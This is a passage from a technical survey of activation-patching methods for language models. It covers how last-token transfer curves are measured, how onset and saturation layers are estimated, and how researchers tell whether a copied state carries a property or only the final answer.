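The second name is the first place where the model can compare the two names. Copying the state at the second name has a growing effect up to layer 16 and almost none from layer 18, where the effect of copying the last token's state jumps. Hindi and English prompts gave the same jump at the same layer. A sweep of the last token alone would have shown the jump at layer 18 but not the earlier stage at the second name. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues traced safety verdicts in vision-language models along a similar path, from the image to the text to the last token.

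The layer where the score jumps is a real finding about the model, but the height it eventually reaches is not. Gopal and colleagues call the last-token column uninformative because copying that position inserts the successful run's decision directly and is "close to an upper bound by construction". This fits the large values from layer 18 on, which mostly reflect how far apart the two runs were to begin with. It doesn't apply to layer 17, where the same copy moved the score by only 0.23.

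Their summary figures show why it matters to look at each layer. They average the effect over layers 10 to 18, a band they chose in a pilot, and find it largest at the second name. For the 53 pairs, the averages are 3.0 at the second name and 1.4 at the last token. Adding layers 19 and 20 would change the averages to 2.5 at the second name and 4.2 at the last token.

Copying the second name's state at a single layer rarely flipped the decision, even at layer 16 or 17. Copying it at every layer from 12 to 17 flipped 43% of the Marathi cases and 64% of the English ones. Also copying the states of the first name and the question mark raised these rates to 57% and 77%. Copying at several layers can help at an earlier position, unlike at the last token, because later tokens may attend to that position at several layers and would then get the donor's state each time.

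### When the last token does the computing

The opposite also happens. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" Patching the last-token state transferred the answer from about layer 18 onward. They asked whether the model had computed the answer there or copied it from elsewhere.

They settled this by tracking the number of days and the starting day separately. With "two days after Monday" as donor and "five days after Thursday" as recipient, copying the last-token state after layer 15 should produce "Saturday" if that state carries only the number of days. In such tests, the model gave the predicted answer 81% of the time. Copying the state at the name of the day worked until about layer 17. The number therefore reaches the last token first and the day follows around layer 18, so the model combines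 them at the last token.

Feucht and colleagues support this with a finer method, a procedure trained to find the small part of the last-token state that carries each quantity. For the questions about days, months and hours, they could replace the number or the starting point separately just before the feed-forward block of layer 18. Just after that block, they could no longer do so cleanly, but they could replace the result. In this task, the inputs reach the last token and the model computes the result there within a few layers.

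In Gao and Gao's labelling task, by contrast, about twenty attention heads in layers 10 to 23 of their models write the class of each example sentence into the label token that follows it. When the model reaches the new sentence, heads in the upper layers compare its class with the stored ones and copy the matching label. The comparison happens at the last token, but it uses classes computed at earlier positions.

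### Why a curve can exceed 1 or fall

Normalised recovery can exceed 1 except after the last layer, where transfer is exactly 1, because $F_l(h_l^D, C_l^R)$ need not lie between the two unmodified outputs. Variengien and Winsor explicitly allow for normalised scores above 1, but *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) states that normalised recovery "cannot legitimately exceed 1".

One addition to the toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose reading the property at layer 12 adds 5 to the logit difference in the donor run and subtracts 5 in the recipient run. At layer 18, an attention head reads the later word again and shifts the logit difference by 2 against whichever answer that word indicates. The donor run ends at 5 − 2 = 3 and the recipient run at −5 + 2 = −3, so the gap between them is 6.

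If the researcher copies the donor's last-token state after any layer from 12 to 17, the state contributes +5. But the head at layer 18 still reads the recipient's answer from the recipient's later word and suppresses that answer, which adds 2 instead of subtracting 2. The patched run ends at 7, and transfer is (7 + 3)/6 = 1.67. A state copied after layer 18 already includes the donor's own correction, so transfer falls to 1.

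If the head supported the answer it found instead of opposing it, the two runs would end at 7 and −7. A copy after layers 12 to 17 would give 5 − 2 = 3, a transfer of 0.71, and the curve would rise a second time, to 1, at layer 18. A head that responds to something both inputs share has the same effect in all three runs and leaves the curve unchanged.

Some attention heads suppress an answer. Gao and Gao found about two dozen that suppress the most recently seen label, and removing them nearly tripled the model's preference for the correct answer. In models that count letters in words, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) attributes about 9% suppression of the correct answer's probability to final-layer heads. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such components can make a partial restoration look complete, or more than complete.

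### Instructions not to use a word

Late suppression is central to *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), which examines why models use a word after being told not to. Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, with and without an instruction like "Do not use the word 'Paris'". When the instruction was included, the model's most likely answer broke it on 624 prompts.

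For 250 prompts, half of them failures, Rana copied the last-token state from the run without the instruction into the run with it. At the first 18 of the model's 28 layers (0 to 17), the copy changed the probability of the forbidden word by less than 0.01. Rana explains that later layers can still read the instruction from other positions, which is the case of low transfer described above.

At later layers, removing the instruction's influence made the forbidden word up to 0.38 more likely in cases where the model had followed the instruction, and up to 0.15 less likely in cases where it had not. Rana infers that in the failures, the instruction had made the word more prominent by naming it.

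Part of this result follows from the curve's fixed endpoint. Layer 27 is the last layer, so copying the activation there must give the word exactly the probability it has without the instruction. The 0.38 that Rana measured there is therefore a second measurement of the instruction's effect on behaviour in the successes.

For the same reason, the sign in the failures depends on which failures are sampled. In 438 of the 624 failures, the model gave the word a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction. The instruction lowered the probability of the word's first token in these cases from 0.94 to 0.86 on average, so a copy at layer 27 would make the word more likely, as in the successes. In the 62 failures where the word was improbable without the instruction, the instruction raised its probability by 0.41. Rana drew the patching sample evenly from five ranges of initial probability,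 which gave these rarer cases much more weight. Over the full set, the instruction made the word more likely in 27% of failures.

The shape of the two curves is more informative. In the successes, the copy raised the word's probability by at most 0.07 up to layer 25, then by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. In the failures, the effect had already reached −0.14 by layer 23. Rana's separate analysis of each layer's contribution shows that attention at layers 25 to 27 suppresses the forbidden word. If those layers read the instruction from earlier positions, they would suppress the word again after a copy at layer 24, which would explain the late rise in the successes. It would also explain why the effect in the failures was largest at layer 24 and slightly smaller at the end, though that difference may be noise.

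Because Rana measured probability, the rise in the successes may look sharper than it would in logits. Gopal and colleagues used the same model and saw the last-token effect jump at layer 18, eight layers before the steep part of Rana's curve. So the layer where the last token becomes decisive can differ widely between tasks within one model.

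## How are the onset and saturation layers estimated?

A sweep gives one mean transfer value per layer, and researchers need a rule to turn this curve into a layer number. If the curve jumps from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring layers, all sensible rules nearly agree. They disagree when it climbs slowly. Suppose mean transfer over 100 pairs is 0 up to layer 9, stays at 1 after layer 20, and takes these values in between:

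| Layer | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean transfer | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1 |

Transfer first exceeds 0.1 at layer 11, exceeds 0.5 at layer 15, and reaches 0.9 at layer 19. It also stays within 0.1 of its plateau from layer 19 on. All layers from 20 on tie for the maximum.

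### Low thresholds and their baselines

The onset layer is the first at which transfer exceeds a low threshold $\tau$. Chance variation can push a curve over a low threshold too early, so a stricter rule requires $k$ layers in a row:

$$l_{\text{onset}} = \min\{\, l : \bar{T}_{l+j} > \tau \ \text{ for } j = 0, \dots, k-1 \,\}$$

Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, tested this kind of rule on probes rather than patching. They trained a probe at each of the 48 layers of a protein-structure model to recognise where small molecules bind. They then repeated the procedure 100 times with shuffled labels, so any onset the rule identified would be false. With $k = 1$, the rule identified an onset in about 70% of shuffled runs. The rate fell to 12% to 17% with $k = 3$ and 4% to 7% with $k = 5$, close to the intended 5%.

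Three layers in a row are weak evidence because neighbouring layers are not independent. Each layer adds only a little to the state it receives, so a value that is high by chance at one layer tends to stay high at the next. In simulated curves with 65 layers and a weak signal starting at layer 20, the three-layer rule gave layer 22 when the noise was independent from layer to layer. When the noise was strongly correlated across layers, the three-layer rule gave layer 1, while the five-layer rule gave the correct layer.

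Values in a transfer curve are correlated across layers, as in a probe curve, because every layer's mean comes from the same pairs. But last-token transfer usually stays very close to 0 until the information reaches the last token, so a falsely early onset is less likely than in a probe curve.

A weaker effect also crosses a fixed threshold later, even if it begins at the same layer. If two effects start from 0 at layer 10 and grow by 0.05 and 0.02 per layer, the first exceeds 0.1 at layer 13 and the second at layer 16. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues simulated pairs of curves that differed only in strength to judge how much delay this difference could cause.

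The threshold must also be higher than the flip rate an unrelated donor produces. Thavarasa and Sukumar copied in the state of another recipient prompt, which flipped about 4% of answers in their main test and up to 6.2% when they varied the rule in the prompt, so a threshold of 0.05 would sometimes be too low. In a task with two answers, the unrelated donor must lead to the same answer as the recipient, or it would flip the recipient's answer at late layers just as the matched donor does.

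Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, show how much the baseline can matter. They chose reading questions that Gemma-3-4B answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another, and copied the last-token state from the successful run into the failing one. Accuracy was 0.10 without a patch, 0.22 after a copy at layer 16 and 0.71 after a copy at layer 17. Measured against the unpatched run, the onset would be layer 16 or earlier. But donors from other questions also raised accuracy, to a plateau of 0.26. That is about chance with four options, and almost any disturbance would raise accuracy on questions the model had got wrong. The matched donor did clearly better than the other donors only at layer 17.

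Statistical significance is a poor substitute for a threshold on the size of the effect. In a translation test with 1,403 examples, Qian and Scherrer measured quality on a scale from 0 to 100. The matched donor scored 0.43 points higher than an unrelated one at layer 16 (p = 0.04) and 4.43 points higher at layer 17. They place the onset at layer 17. Using the first significant difference would place it at layer 16, and with more examples might place it earlier.

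### From one half to the plateau

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues use the midpoint layer, where mean transfer first exceeds one half. If the curve is steepest in the middle, a small error in the mean hardly changes this layer. The midpoint does depend on how far the patch moves the recipient's last-token state towards the donor's. For image pairs in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, it was layer 44 with a full copy, layer 45 with three quarters of the distance, and layer 46 with half. With a quarter of the distance, mean transfer never exceeded 0.18.

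The layer estimated with a high threshold depends on the slowest pairs to flip. With 20 pairs, a flip rate of 0.9 requires 18 flips, so the third-slowest pair determines the layer. Thavarasa and Sukumar use this threshold to mark where the last token begins to carry the answer word.

A curve can also pass 0.9 long before it settles. In the toy model with a head that suppresses the recipient's answer, transfer was 1.67 for copies after layers 12 to 17 and exactly 1 from layer 18 on. Transfer first reaches 0.9 at layer 12, but the plateau starts at layer 18. The saturation layer avoids this error because it requires transfer to stay within the margin at every later layer. But a single dip near the end can move it several layers later.

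For probes, and for patches at other positions, nobody knows in advance how high the curve will rise. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues therefore measure saturation as a share of the observed gain:

$$l_{90} = \min\{\, l : M_l \geq M_0 + 0.9\,(M_{\max} - M_0) \,\}$$

where $M_l$ is the score at layer $l$ and $M_0$ the score at the first layer. They point out that any noise in the observed maximum carries over into $l_{90}$. At the last token, researchers can use the known final value of 1 instead.

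### The layer of maximum effect

Choosing the layer with the largest effect works if the curve has one clear peak, but if the curve levels off, the choice depends on noise. Suppose the true flip rate is 0.99 at each of ten layers, and different pairs happen to fail at each one. All ten layers are equally likely to have the highest measured rate. That rate will also tend to overstate the true one, because it is the largest of ten noisy estimates.

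Thavarasa and Sukumar committed to this rule before their main experiment. When they tried five conditions in Gemma-3-4B, such as "greater than 3" or "is a vowel", it selected layers 27, 20, 29, 20 and 22. But the flip rate was at least 0.97 from layer 21 on for all five, so the apparent difference between layers 22 and 29 reflects at most 3% of the items. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, this rule selected layer 27 and another rule selected layer 23 on the same English task. They acknowledge that single items determined the maximum there.

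The guaranteed result at the final layer is also a problem because, if transfer never exceeds 1, that layer always has the maximum or ties for it. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), which patches models whose answers a learned prefix has changed, leaves out the final block because the result there is almost guaranteed.

### Sudden switches or gradual accumulation

Two very different sets of pairs could produce the example curve. In the first, every pair switches abruptly from 0 to 1, but at different layers: nine pairs at each layer from 10 to 20, and one more at layer 15. If $s_i$ is the layer at which pair $i$ switches, the mean is simply the share of pairs that have switched so far:

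$$\bar{T}_l = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\, i : s_i \leq l \,\}$$

In the first set, the mean effect rises over eleven layers, although each decision takes at most one layer. In the second set, the effect builds gradually in all 100 pairs, and each pair follows the mean curve exactly.

| | Abrupt pairs | Gradual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean transfer at layer 15 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Pairs with transfer between 0.1 and 0.9 at layer 15 | 0 | 100 |
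| Standard deviation across pairs at layer 15 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Layers a pair takes to go from below 0.1 to above 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| Flip rate at layers 14 and 15 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0, 1 |

The last row is based on the assumption that the two unmodified runs prefer their answers equally strongly, so an answer changes when transfer passes one half. Under this assumption, the flip rate rises slowly for the abrupt pairs and jumps for the gradual ones. The flip rate alone is weak evidence of how a single decision forms, because even a logit difference that changes gradually crosses zero at a particular layer.

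A wide rise in the mean curve may only show that pairs cross at different layers. To tell whether the model decides gradually, a researcher needs to keep the curve for each pair and record its crossing layer and the width of its rise. These curves should use the logit difference, because probability can make a gradual change look abrupt. In the vision-language models of Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues, 153 of 160 pairs crossed one half within one layer of the mean curve's midpoint, so differences between pairs added little to the width.

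When Qian and Scherrer copied a state from a run that translates into English, the output of Gemma-3-4B moved closer to the English reference mostly in one step, between layers 15 and 16. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same measure climbed from layer 10 to layer 13, and they call such transitions "ramps rather than steps". Because they compare average quality over many sentences, the ramp could come from a gradual change for each sentence or from sentences that switch abruptly at different layers.

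Their own onset rule finds, for each example, the first layer at which the copied state switches the output to the donor's language, judged by letters that only one of the two languages uses. It then takes the median over all the examples that switch. For the abrupt pairs above, this median is layer 15, the same as the midpoint of the mean. A median can still mislead if the layers form two groups. If half the pairs switched at layer 10 and half at layer 20, the median would be layer 15, even though no pair switched there.

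The median also leaves out examples that never switch. When the donor run translated into English, the median was between layers 15 and 17, and 68% to 94% of outputs were in English at the best layer. For the closely related Swedish and Norwegian (Nynorsk), the median was layer 24, but at most 12% of outputs were in the donor's language, so the median describes a small minority of the examples. Qian and Scherrer therefore report the two numbers together. They also excluded one combination because 92% of its unpatched outputs already counted as being in the donor's language.

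### Intervals over pairs

Most of the statistical uncertainty in a transfer curve comes from the choice of pairs, because repeating the same run gives nearly the same result. A bootstrap estimates this uncertainty. The researcher draws a new sample of pairs with replacement, computes the mean curve and its layer again, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the resulting layers form the interval. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues give these intervals for the midpoint layers of their image pairs:

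| Direction and metric | Qwen2.5-VL-32B (28 pairs) | InternVL3-8B (15 pairs) | Gemma-3-12B (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe into unsafe, probability | 44 (44–45) | 18 (18–19) | 26 (25–26) |
| Safe into unsafe, logit difference | 45 (45–45) | 19 (19–19) | 26 (25–26) |
| Unsafe into safe, probability | 45 (45–46) | 20 (20–20) | 25 (25–26) |
| Unsafe into safe, logit difference | 45 (45–45) | 20 (19–20) | 25 (25–26) |

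The intervals are narrow despite the small samples because the curves are steep, but they reflect only the variation from the choice of pairs. For InternVL3-8B measured by probability, the intervals for the two directions do not overlap.

An interval for the midpoint also doesn't show how widely individual pairs vary. With the 100 abrupt pairs, a bootstrap gives an interval of about layers 14 to 16, although the pairs switch anywhere from layer 10 to layer 20. With 25 pairs distributed the same way, it gives about 13 to 17.

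Resampling single pairs makes the interval too narrow when many pairs share a template, a picture or a donor. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) advise researchers to account for shared donors and to choose a resampling unit that suits the design, such as the prompt or the template. When Rahimimovassagh and colleagues resampled whole families of related proteins instead of single proteins, their intervals became about twice as wide.

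Other patching results are much less stable than these midpoint layers. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of patching individual connections in GPT-2 small. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across inputs was about half the mean. They then used a faster approximation of patching to select the important connections in three models, repeating the selection on 100 resampled datasets. On average, two selections for the same model and task shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. With paraphrased prompts, the figure was 80%. They tentatively suggest 80% agreement over at least 100 resamples as a minimum for calling such a result stable.

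Finding a steep rise is easier than selecting connections, because many connections score near the cut-off, while a steep curve has only one or two layers near the threshold. Where the curve is flat near the threshold, small changes in the sample can again move the estimated layer a long way.

### Layers left out of the sweep

Some studies save time by testing only some layers. Qian and Scherrer first tested every layer for one combination of languages. For the other combinations, they tested 18 of Gemma's 34 layers, spaced closely where the effects had appeared.

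Gaps between tested layers can make the estimate too late. Suppose a researcher tests every fourth layer and finds a transfer of 0.1 at layer 12 and 0.8 at layer 16. The reported midpoint is 16, but the true one could be 13, 14, 15 or 16. A bootstrap won't reveal this error, because every resample may well give layer 16. The researcher can fix it by testing layers 13, 14 and 15. Rules that require several layers in a row also need every layer tested, because five tested layers with gaps between them cover more depth than five adjacent ones.

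### How metric and direction shift the estimate

Measuring probability can make the estimated saturation layer earlier, as in the six-layer example above. It also tends to make the estimated onset later, because probability is flat near 0 too. If the logit difference is −4 in the recipient run and +4 in the donor run, a transfer of 0.2 by logit difference is only 0.07 by probability.

When the two inputs' preferences differ in strength, the direction of the copy affects the flip rate even if the transfer curves are identical. Suppose one input gives a logit difference of −1 and the other +7. Copying from the second into the first flips the answer once transfer exceeds 1/8, while copying in the other direction requires transfer above 7/8. If every pair follows the example curve, the answer flips at layer 11 in the first direction and layer 19 in the second. Pooling the two directions would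 then give a flip rate of one half from layer 11 to layer 18, which could be misread as a two-stage process in the model.

### What a report should state

A layer number is hard to interpret or reproduce without the following details:

- the rule and its threshold, including any requirement for several layers in a row, and the baseline from unrelated donors
- the metric, and whether the mean is over transfer values or over flips
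- the direction of the copy, with separate results if the study used both
- the layers tested, whether their numbering starts at 0 or 1, and whether the copy is made before or after the layer
- the number of pairs before and after filtering
- the interval, the unit of resampling, and the spread of the per-pair crossing layers

Kadu and colleagues add that authors should record whether they fixed their criteria before or after seeing the data. Repeating the estimate with small changes also helps. For example, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues dropped all pairs with a logit-difference gap below 1 and found the same midpoint layers.

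A report on InternVL3-8B could read: "We used the 15 of 60 image pairs that the model judged correctly. Mean transfer, measured by probability, first exceeded 0.5 at layer 18 of 28 (95% interval 18–19, from resampling pairs) when we copied safe states into unsafe runs, and at layer 20 (20–20) in the other direction."

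## Does the copied state carry the property or only the answer?

Under the earlier rule, numbers above 5 mean "dog" and all others mean "cat". Suppose the recipient's number is 7, the donor's is 3, and copying the donor's last-token state changes the recipient's answer from "dog" to "cat". The state may have carried the information that the condition is false, which later layers turned into "cat" using the recipient's rule. Or it may have carried the answer "cat", already computed in the donor run. Both explanations predict the same change, so a transfer curve for this pair cannot distinguish them.

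After the last layer, patching certainly copies the answer, because the copied state alone determines the next token. A plateau in the curve may therefore begin where the state carries the property and continue through layers where it carries only the finished answer. To find where the change happens, researchers need inputs for which copying the property and copying the answer would produce different outputs, or donors that lack part of the information.

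### Donors whose condition and answer disagree

Thavarasa and Sukumar built such inputs from the dog/cat rule. They crossed two versions of the rule, standard and swapped, with a true or false condition, which gave four prompts. One is the recipient and the other three are donors.

| Prompt | Rule for numbers above 5 | Number | Condition | Own answer | Output if the copied state carries the truth value | Output if it carries the answer word |
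|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | dog | 7 | true | dog | | |
| Changed number | dog | 3 | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule | cat | 7 | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Both changes | cat | 3 | false | dog | cat | dog |

The changed-number donor forms an ordinary matched pair with the recipient and flips the answer under either explanation. The other two donors distinguish between the two explanations. If the state carries the truth value, the swapped-rule donor should have no effect, even though its own answer is "cat". The donor with both changes should flip the answer to "cat", even though its own answer, like the recipient's, is "dog".

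In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, last-token copies at layers 20 to 22 followed the truth value. The swapped-rule donor flipped none of the answers, and the donor with both changes flipped 97% to 100%. At layer 23 the pattern reversed, and the swapped-rule donor flipped 99% of the answers while the donor with both changes flipped 0%. A study using only the changed-number donor would have missed this boundary, because that donor flips nearly every answer both before and after it.

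The researchers also copied the state at the position of the number. This flipped the most answers at layers 14 (83%) and 15 (75%) and had no effect by layer 20. They conclude that the model evaluates the condition at the number and later moves the result to the last token. The loss of effect shows that the information required for the answer has reached the last token by layer 20. The peak is weaker evidence of where the model evaluates the condition. If only the number differs between the two inputs, copying its state after the first layer should also flip nearly every answer, simply because it replaces one number with another.

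For the same reason, the last token might receive the number itself and compare it with 5 only later. Thavarasa and Sukumar give two arguments against this. The first is that patching at the number's position stops having an effect, but that would also happen if the number had been copied to the last token. The second is that copying the state along a single learned "truth" direction closed 0.67 of the logit-difference gap, compared with 0.03 for a random direction of equal length. They acknowledge that a patch between rules with different thresholds would settle the question. For example, the donor could have the number 4 and the rule "greater than 3", so that its condition is true. Patching its state into a recipient with the rule "greater than 5" would give "dog" if the state carries the truth value and "cat" if it carries the number.

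From layer 23 on, the copied state may carry the donor's answer word, or it may carry both the donor's truth value and the donor's version of the rule. Either would lead to the donor's answer, so telling them apart requires a further test with new answer words, described below.

### The same test in three models and six languages

Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the experiment in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, with prompts in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala. They translated the rule and the worked examples but kept the numerals and the answer words. Before running the 18 combinations, they set a criterion for deciding that a layer carries the truth value separately from the answer. At the layer where the changed-number donor flipped the most answers, the donor with both changes had to flip at least 60% of answers and the swapped-rule donor at most 20%.

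Seventeen of the 18 combinations passed. Qwen3-8B failed in Tamil, where the donor with both changes flipped 57% of answers. This was probably due to the weakness of the maximum-effect rule described earlier, since the changed-number donor flips at least 95% of answers in Qwen3-8B from layer 23 on. Tamil also passed at layer 23, where the donor with both changes had its strongest effect.

In the two larger models, the copied state shifts gradually from carrying the truth value to carrying the answer word. In Qwen3-8B, copies followed the truth value most closely at layer 23 and the answer word only from layer 30, in all six languages. In Gemma-3-12B, copies followed the truth value most closely at layer 27, and began to follow the answer word between layer 29 in Chinese and layer 35 in Indonesian and Sinhala. Between these two stages, the donor with both changes flipped between none and 55%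 of answers on average, while the changed-number donor still flipped most of them. This is probably because the state at these layers already contains some information about the answer word along with the truth value, and the two agree in the changed-number donor but conflict in the donor with both changes. For an ordinary matched pair in Qwen3-8B, a plateau from layer 23 on therefore shows that enough information to determine the answer has reached the last token, but the state may not mainly carry the answer word until layer 30.

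With only two possible answers, any patch that suppresses "dog" tends to produce "cat", so the researchers also gave Gemma-3-4B a rule with three ranges of numbers and three answers, "dog", "cat" and "cow", and rotated the answers instead of swapping them. The boundary again fell between layers 22 and 23. Below it, the donor with only the number changed flipped 100% of answers to the predicted word, the donor with both changes flipped 98%, and the donor with only the rule changed flipped none. The same boundary appeared when the answers were actions a deployed system might take, such as "block" and "allow".

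Donors that differ in one variable at a time can test a more complicated computation. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to report one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, where $D$ gives the digit's position. The answer is $\lfloor N/B^D \rfloor \bmod B$. A probe could recover the quotient $N/B^D$ almost perfectly at the input position that holds $D$, which suggested that the model computed the quotient there and sent it to the output.

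To test this, they replaced what the output positions read from $D$'s position, using donors that differed only in $N$, only in $B$ or only in $D$. If this route carried the quotient, which depends on all three, every type of donor should have changed the output. Donors with a different $N$ or $B$ changed nothing, while those with a different $D$ produced the donor's answer in 99.8% of cases. The route therefore carries the requested position, not the quotient. The experiment patched attention keys and values, but the same choice of donors would work for last-token states.

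### Copying only part of the state

If the state at layer 23 contains a general instruction such as "use the second answer", it should work with any two answer words. Thavarasa and Sukumar searched for such an instruction by copying only a small part of the state:

$$h^R \leftarrow h^R + QQ^{\top}(h^D - h^R)$$

Here $h^R$ and $h^D$ are the recipient's and donor's last-token states, and the columns of $Q$ are 1, 2, 4 or 8 perpendicular directions. The update replaces the recipient's values along these directions with the donor's and leaves the rest of the recipient's state unchanged. $Q$ was trained on 48 dog/cat items to make the patched model give the donor's answer. This is a simplified form of distributed alignment search, which uses training to find the part of a state that carries a given variable.

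On 32 new dog/cat items, the learned subspace produced the intended answer every time in all three models, even with a single direction. On prompts with the answers "fox" and "owl", the same subspace flipped at most 1.3% of answers in Gemma-3-4B and none in the other two models. But it worked in 97% to 100% of cases on dog/cat prompts in Tamil and Chinese, which were tested only in Gemma-3-4B. The subspace moved information that was tied to the two answer words and depended little on the language of the rule.

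Training on one pair of words might have been too narrow to find a general instruction, so they trained another subspace on dog/cat and block/allow together. It worked perfectly for both pairs but flipped at most 0.9% of fox/owl answers. Its success with flag/approve varied from 0% to 46% depending on the number of directions, perhaps because these words resemble "block" and "allow". These results favour the interpretation that layer 23 carries the answer word. They don't rule out a general instruction at another layer or position, or in a form that a linear subspace cannot isolate.

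Without the test on new words, the perfect score would have looked like proof that the researchers had found the model's routing mechanism. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, had already warned that a learned subspace can produce the intended output by a route the model does not normally use. They call this an interpretability illusion. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

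$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose the recipient has $x = 1$ and the donor $x = 5$, and a researcher copies the donor's state along the direction halfway between the first two units. The recipient's hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's. The output changes because the difference between the two inputs in the first unit has activated the second, so the match is misleading evidence that this direction carries $x$ through the network.

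Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. They trained one direction in the hidden units of a feed-forward layer and another in the residual stream, both at the last token, to carry the position of the correct name. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the model favors neither name on average, and above 100% it favors the wrong one.

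| Part copied | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. Copying the layer's whole hidden state had a small effect in the opposite direction, and it is a warning sign when patching a part works much better than patching the whole. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects.

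Information in the residual stream can bypass a feed-forward layer, so a direction inside that layer can have no effect in normal use and still change the output when a researcher sets it. Information cannot bypass the complete residual stream at the last token, so Makelov and colleagues consider patches there safer. They also advise checking a learned direction by more than its effect on the final output. Copying the whole last-token state avoids misleading learned directions, but it does not show which of the state's contents changed the output.

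Thavarasa and Sukumar overstate what their test on new answer words can do when they call it the "direct antidote" to such illusions. Their subspace was in the residual stream, and it failed because it was specific to two words, which is a different fault from using a dormant route. The misleading direction in GPT-2 worked even on sentences that Makelov and colleagues had kept out of training. A test on new inputs can therefore miss a dormant route if the route also works on those inputs.

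The term "illusion" is itself in dispute. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, show that the test for a disconnected part can also reject a correct explanation. In the three-unit network, copying only the third unit gives the right output of 5. If the researcher first removes the part of that direction that the output weights cancel, the output is only 1.8, so the one unit that does the work would count as an illusion. They also note that the feed-forward direction in GPT-2 changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they consider a failure to find anything. (Geiger is an author of both the reply and the 2024 version of the paper it criticises.)

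Wu and colleagues raise another objection in their reply that applies directly to last-token patching. In their factual recall experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to make the model return the donor's answer, and that many directions could do so. They recommend training on many examples and testing on separate ones. Both groups thus agree that flipping the answer on the training pair shows little.

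More flexible methods make the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the functions that map internal states to variables can be arbitrarily complex. A perfect score in such a test would not be evidence of how the network works. Thavarasa and Sukumar used linear subspaces, which are far more restricted, and still got a perfect score without finding a general mechanism.

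### Donors that lack the recipient's content

Instead of changing what the donor's answer would be, a researcher can use donors that contain only some of the information. Qian and Scherrer compared four kinds of donor in their experiments on translation and reading comprehension. As before, the donor is a good run and the recipient a bad run on the same content. In translation, for example, the good run might translate a sentence into English, and the bad run might translate the same sentence into Chinese from a language the model knows poorly. For item $i$, with last-token states $h_i^D$ and $h_i^R$ at a given layer, the patched state is one of the following:

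| Donor | Patched state | What it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | $h_i^D$ | the item's content and anything shared by all good runs |
| Shuffled | $h_j^D$ from another item $j$ | another item's content and anything shared |
| Mean | $\gamma \bar{h}^D$, the average over all good runs, rescaled by $\gamma$ to normal length | only what the good runs share |
| Mean difference | $h_i^R + (\bar{h}^D - \bar{h}^R)$ | the average shift from bad runs to good ones, added to the recipient's own state |

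If all four donors have the same effect, the effect cannot depend on the item's content. If only the matched donor works, it does.

The first change in Gemma-3-4B was a switch to English. In 980 items, the donor translated into English and the recipient into another language. The researchers measured how much each patch raised the output's chrF++ score against a correct English translation of the recipient's sentence. This metric scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100.

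| Donor | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

At these two layers, a donor that was translating a different sentence worked as well as the matched one. The model still translated the recipient's sentence, but into the donor's language. This is good evidence that the copied state carried an output language and not a finished translation. Adding the mean difference, a single fixed vector, to the recipient's own state was also enough to cause the switch.

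Content transferred later, at layer 17, the onset described earlier. In the 1,403 translation examples behind that estimate, donor and recipient had the same target language, so a patch could improve only the content. At this layer, the matched donor raised quality by 1.8 points, the shuffled donor lowered it, and the mean donor made almost no difference. In reading comprehension, the matched donor raised accuracy from 0.22 to 0.71, while the mean donor did no better than the shuffled one.

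Another experiment supports the same order. Qian and Scherrer used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They removed the components of each donor state that were active in fewer than 90% of the items. Removing these item-specific components improved the English output by 4.6 points at layer 16, but lowered it by 3.6 points at layer 17 and by 18.5 at layer 28. Removing random components was worse at every layer they compared, so the loss at layer 17 was not just a result of making the state smaller.

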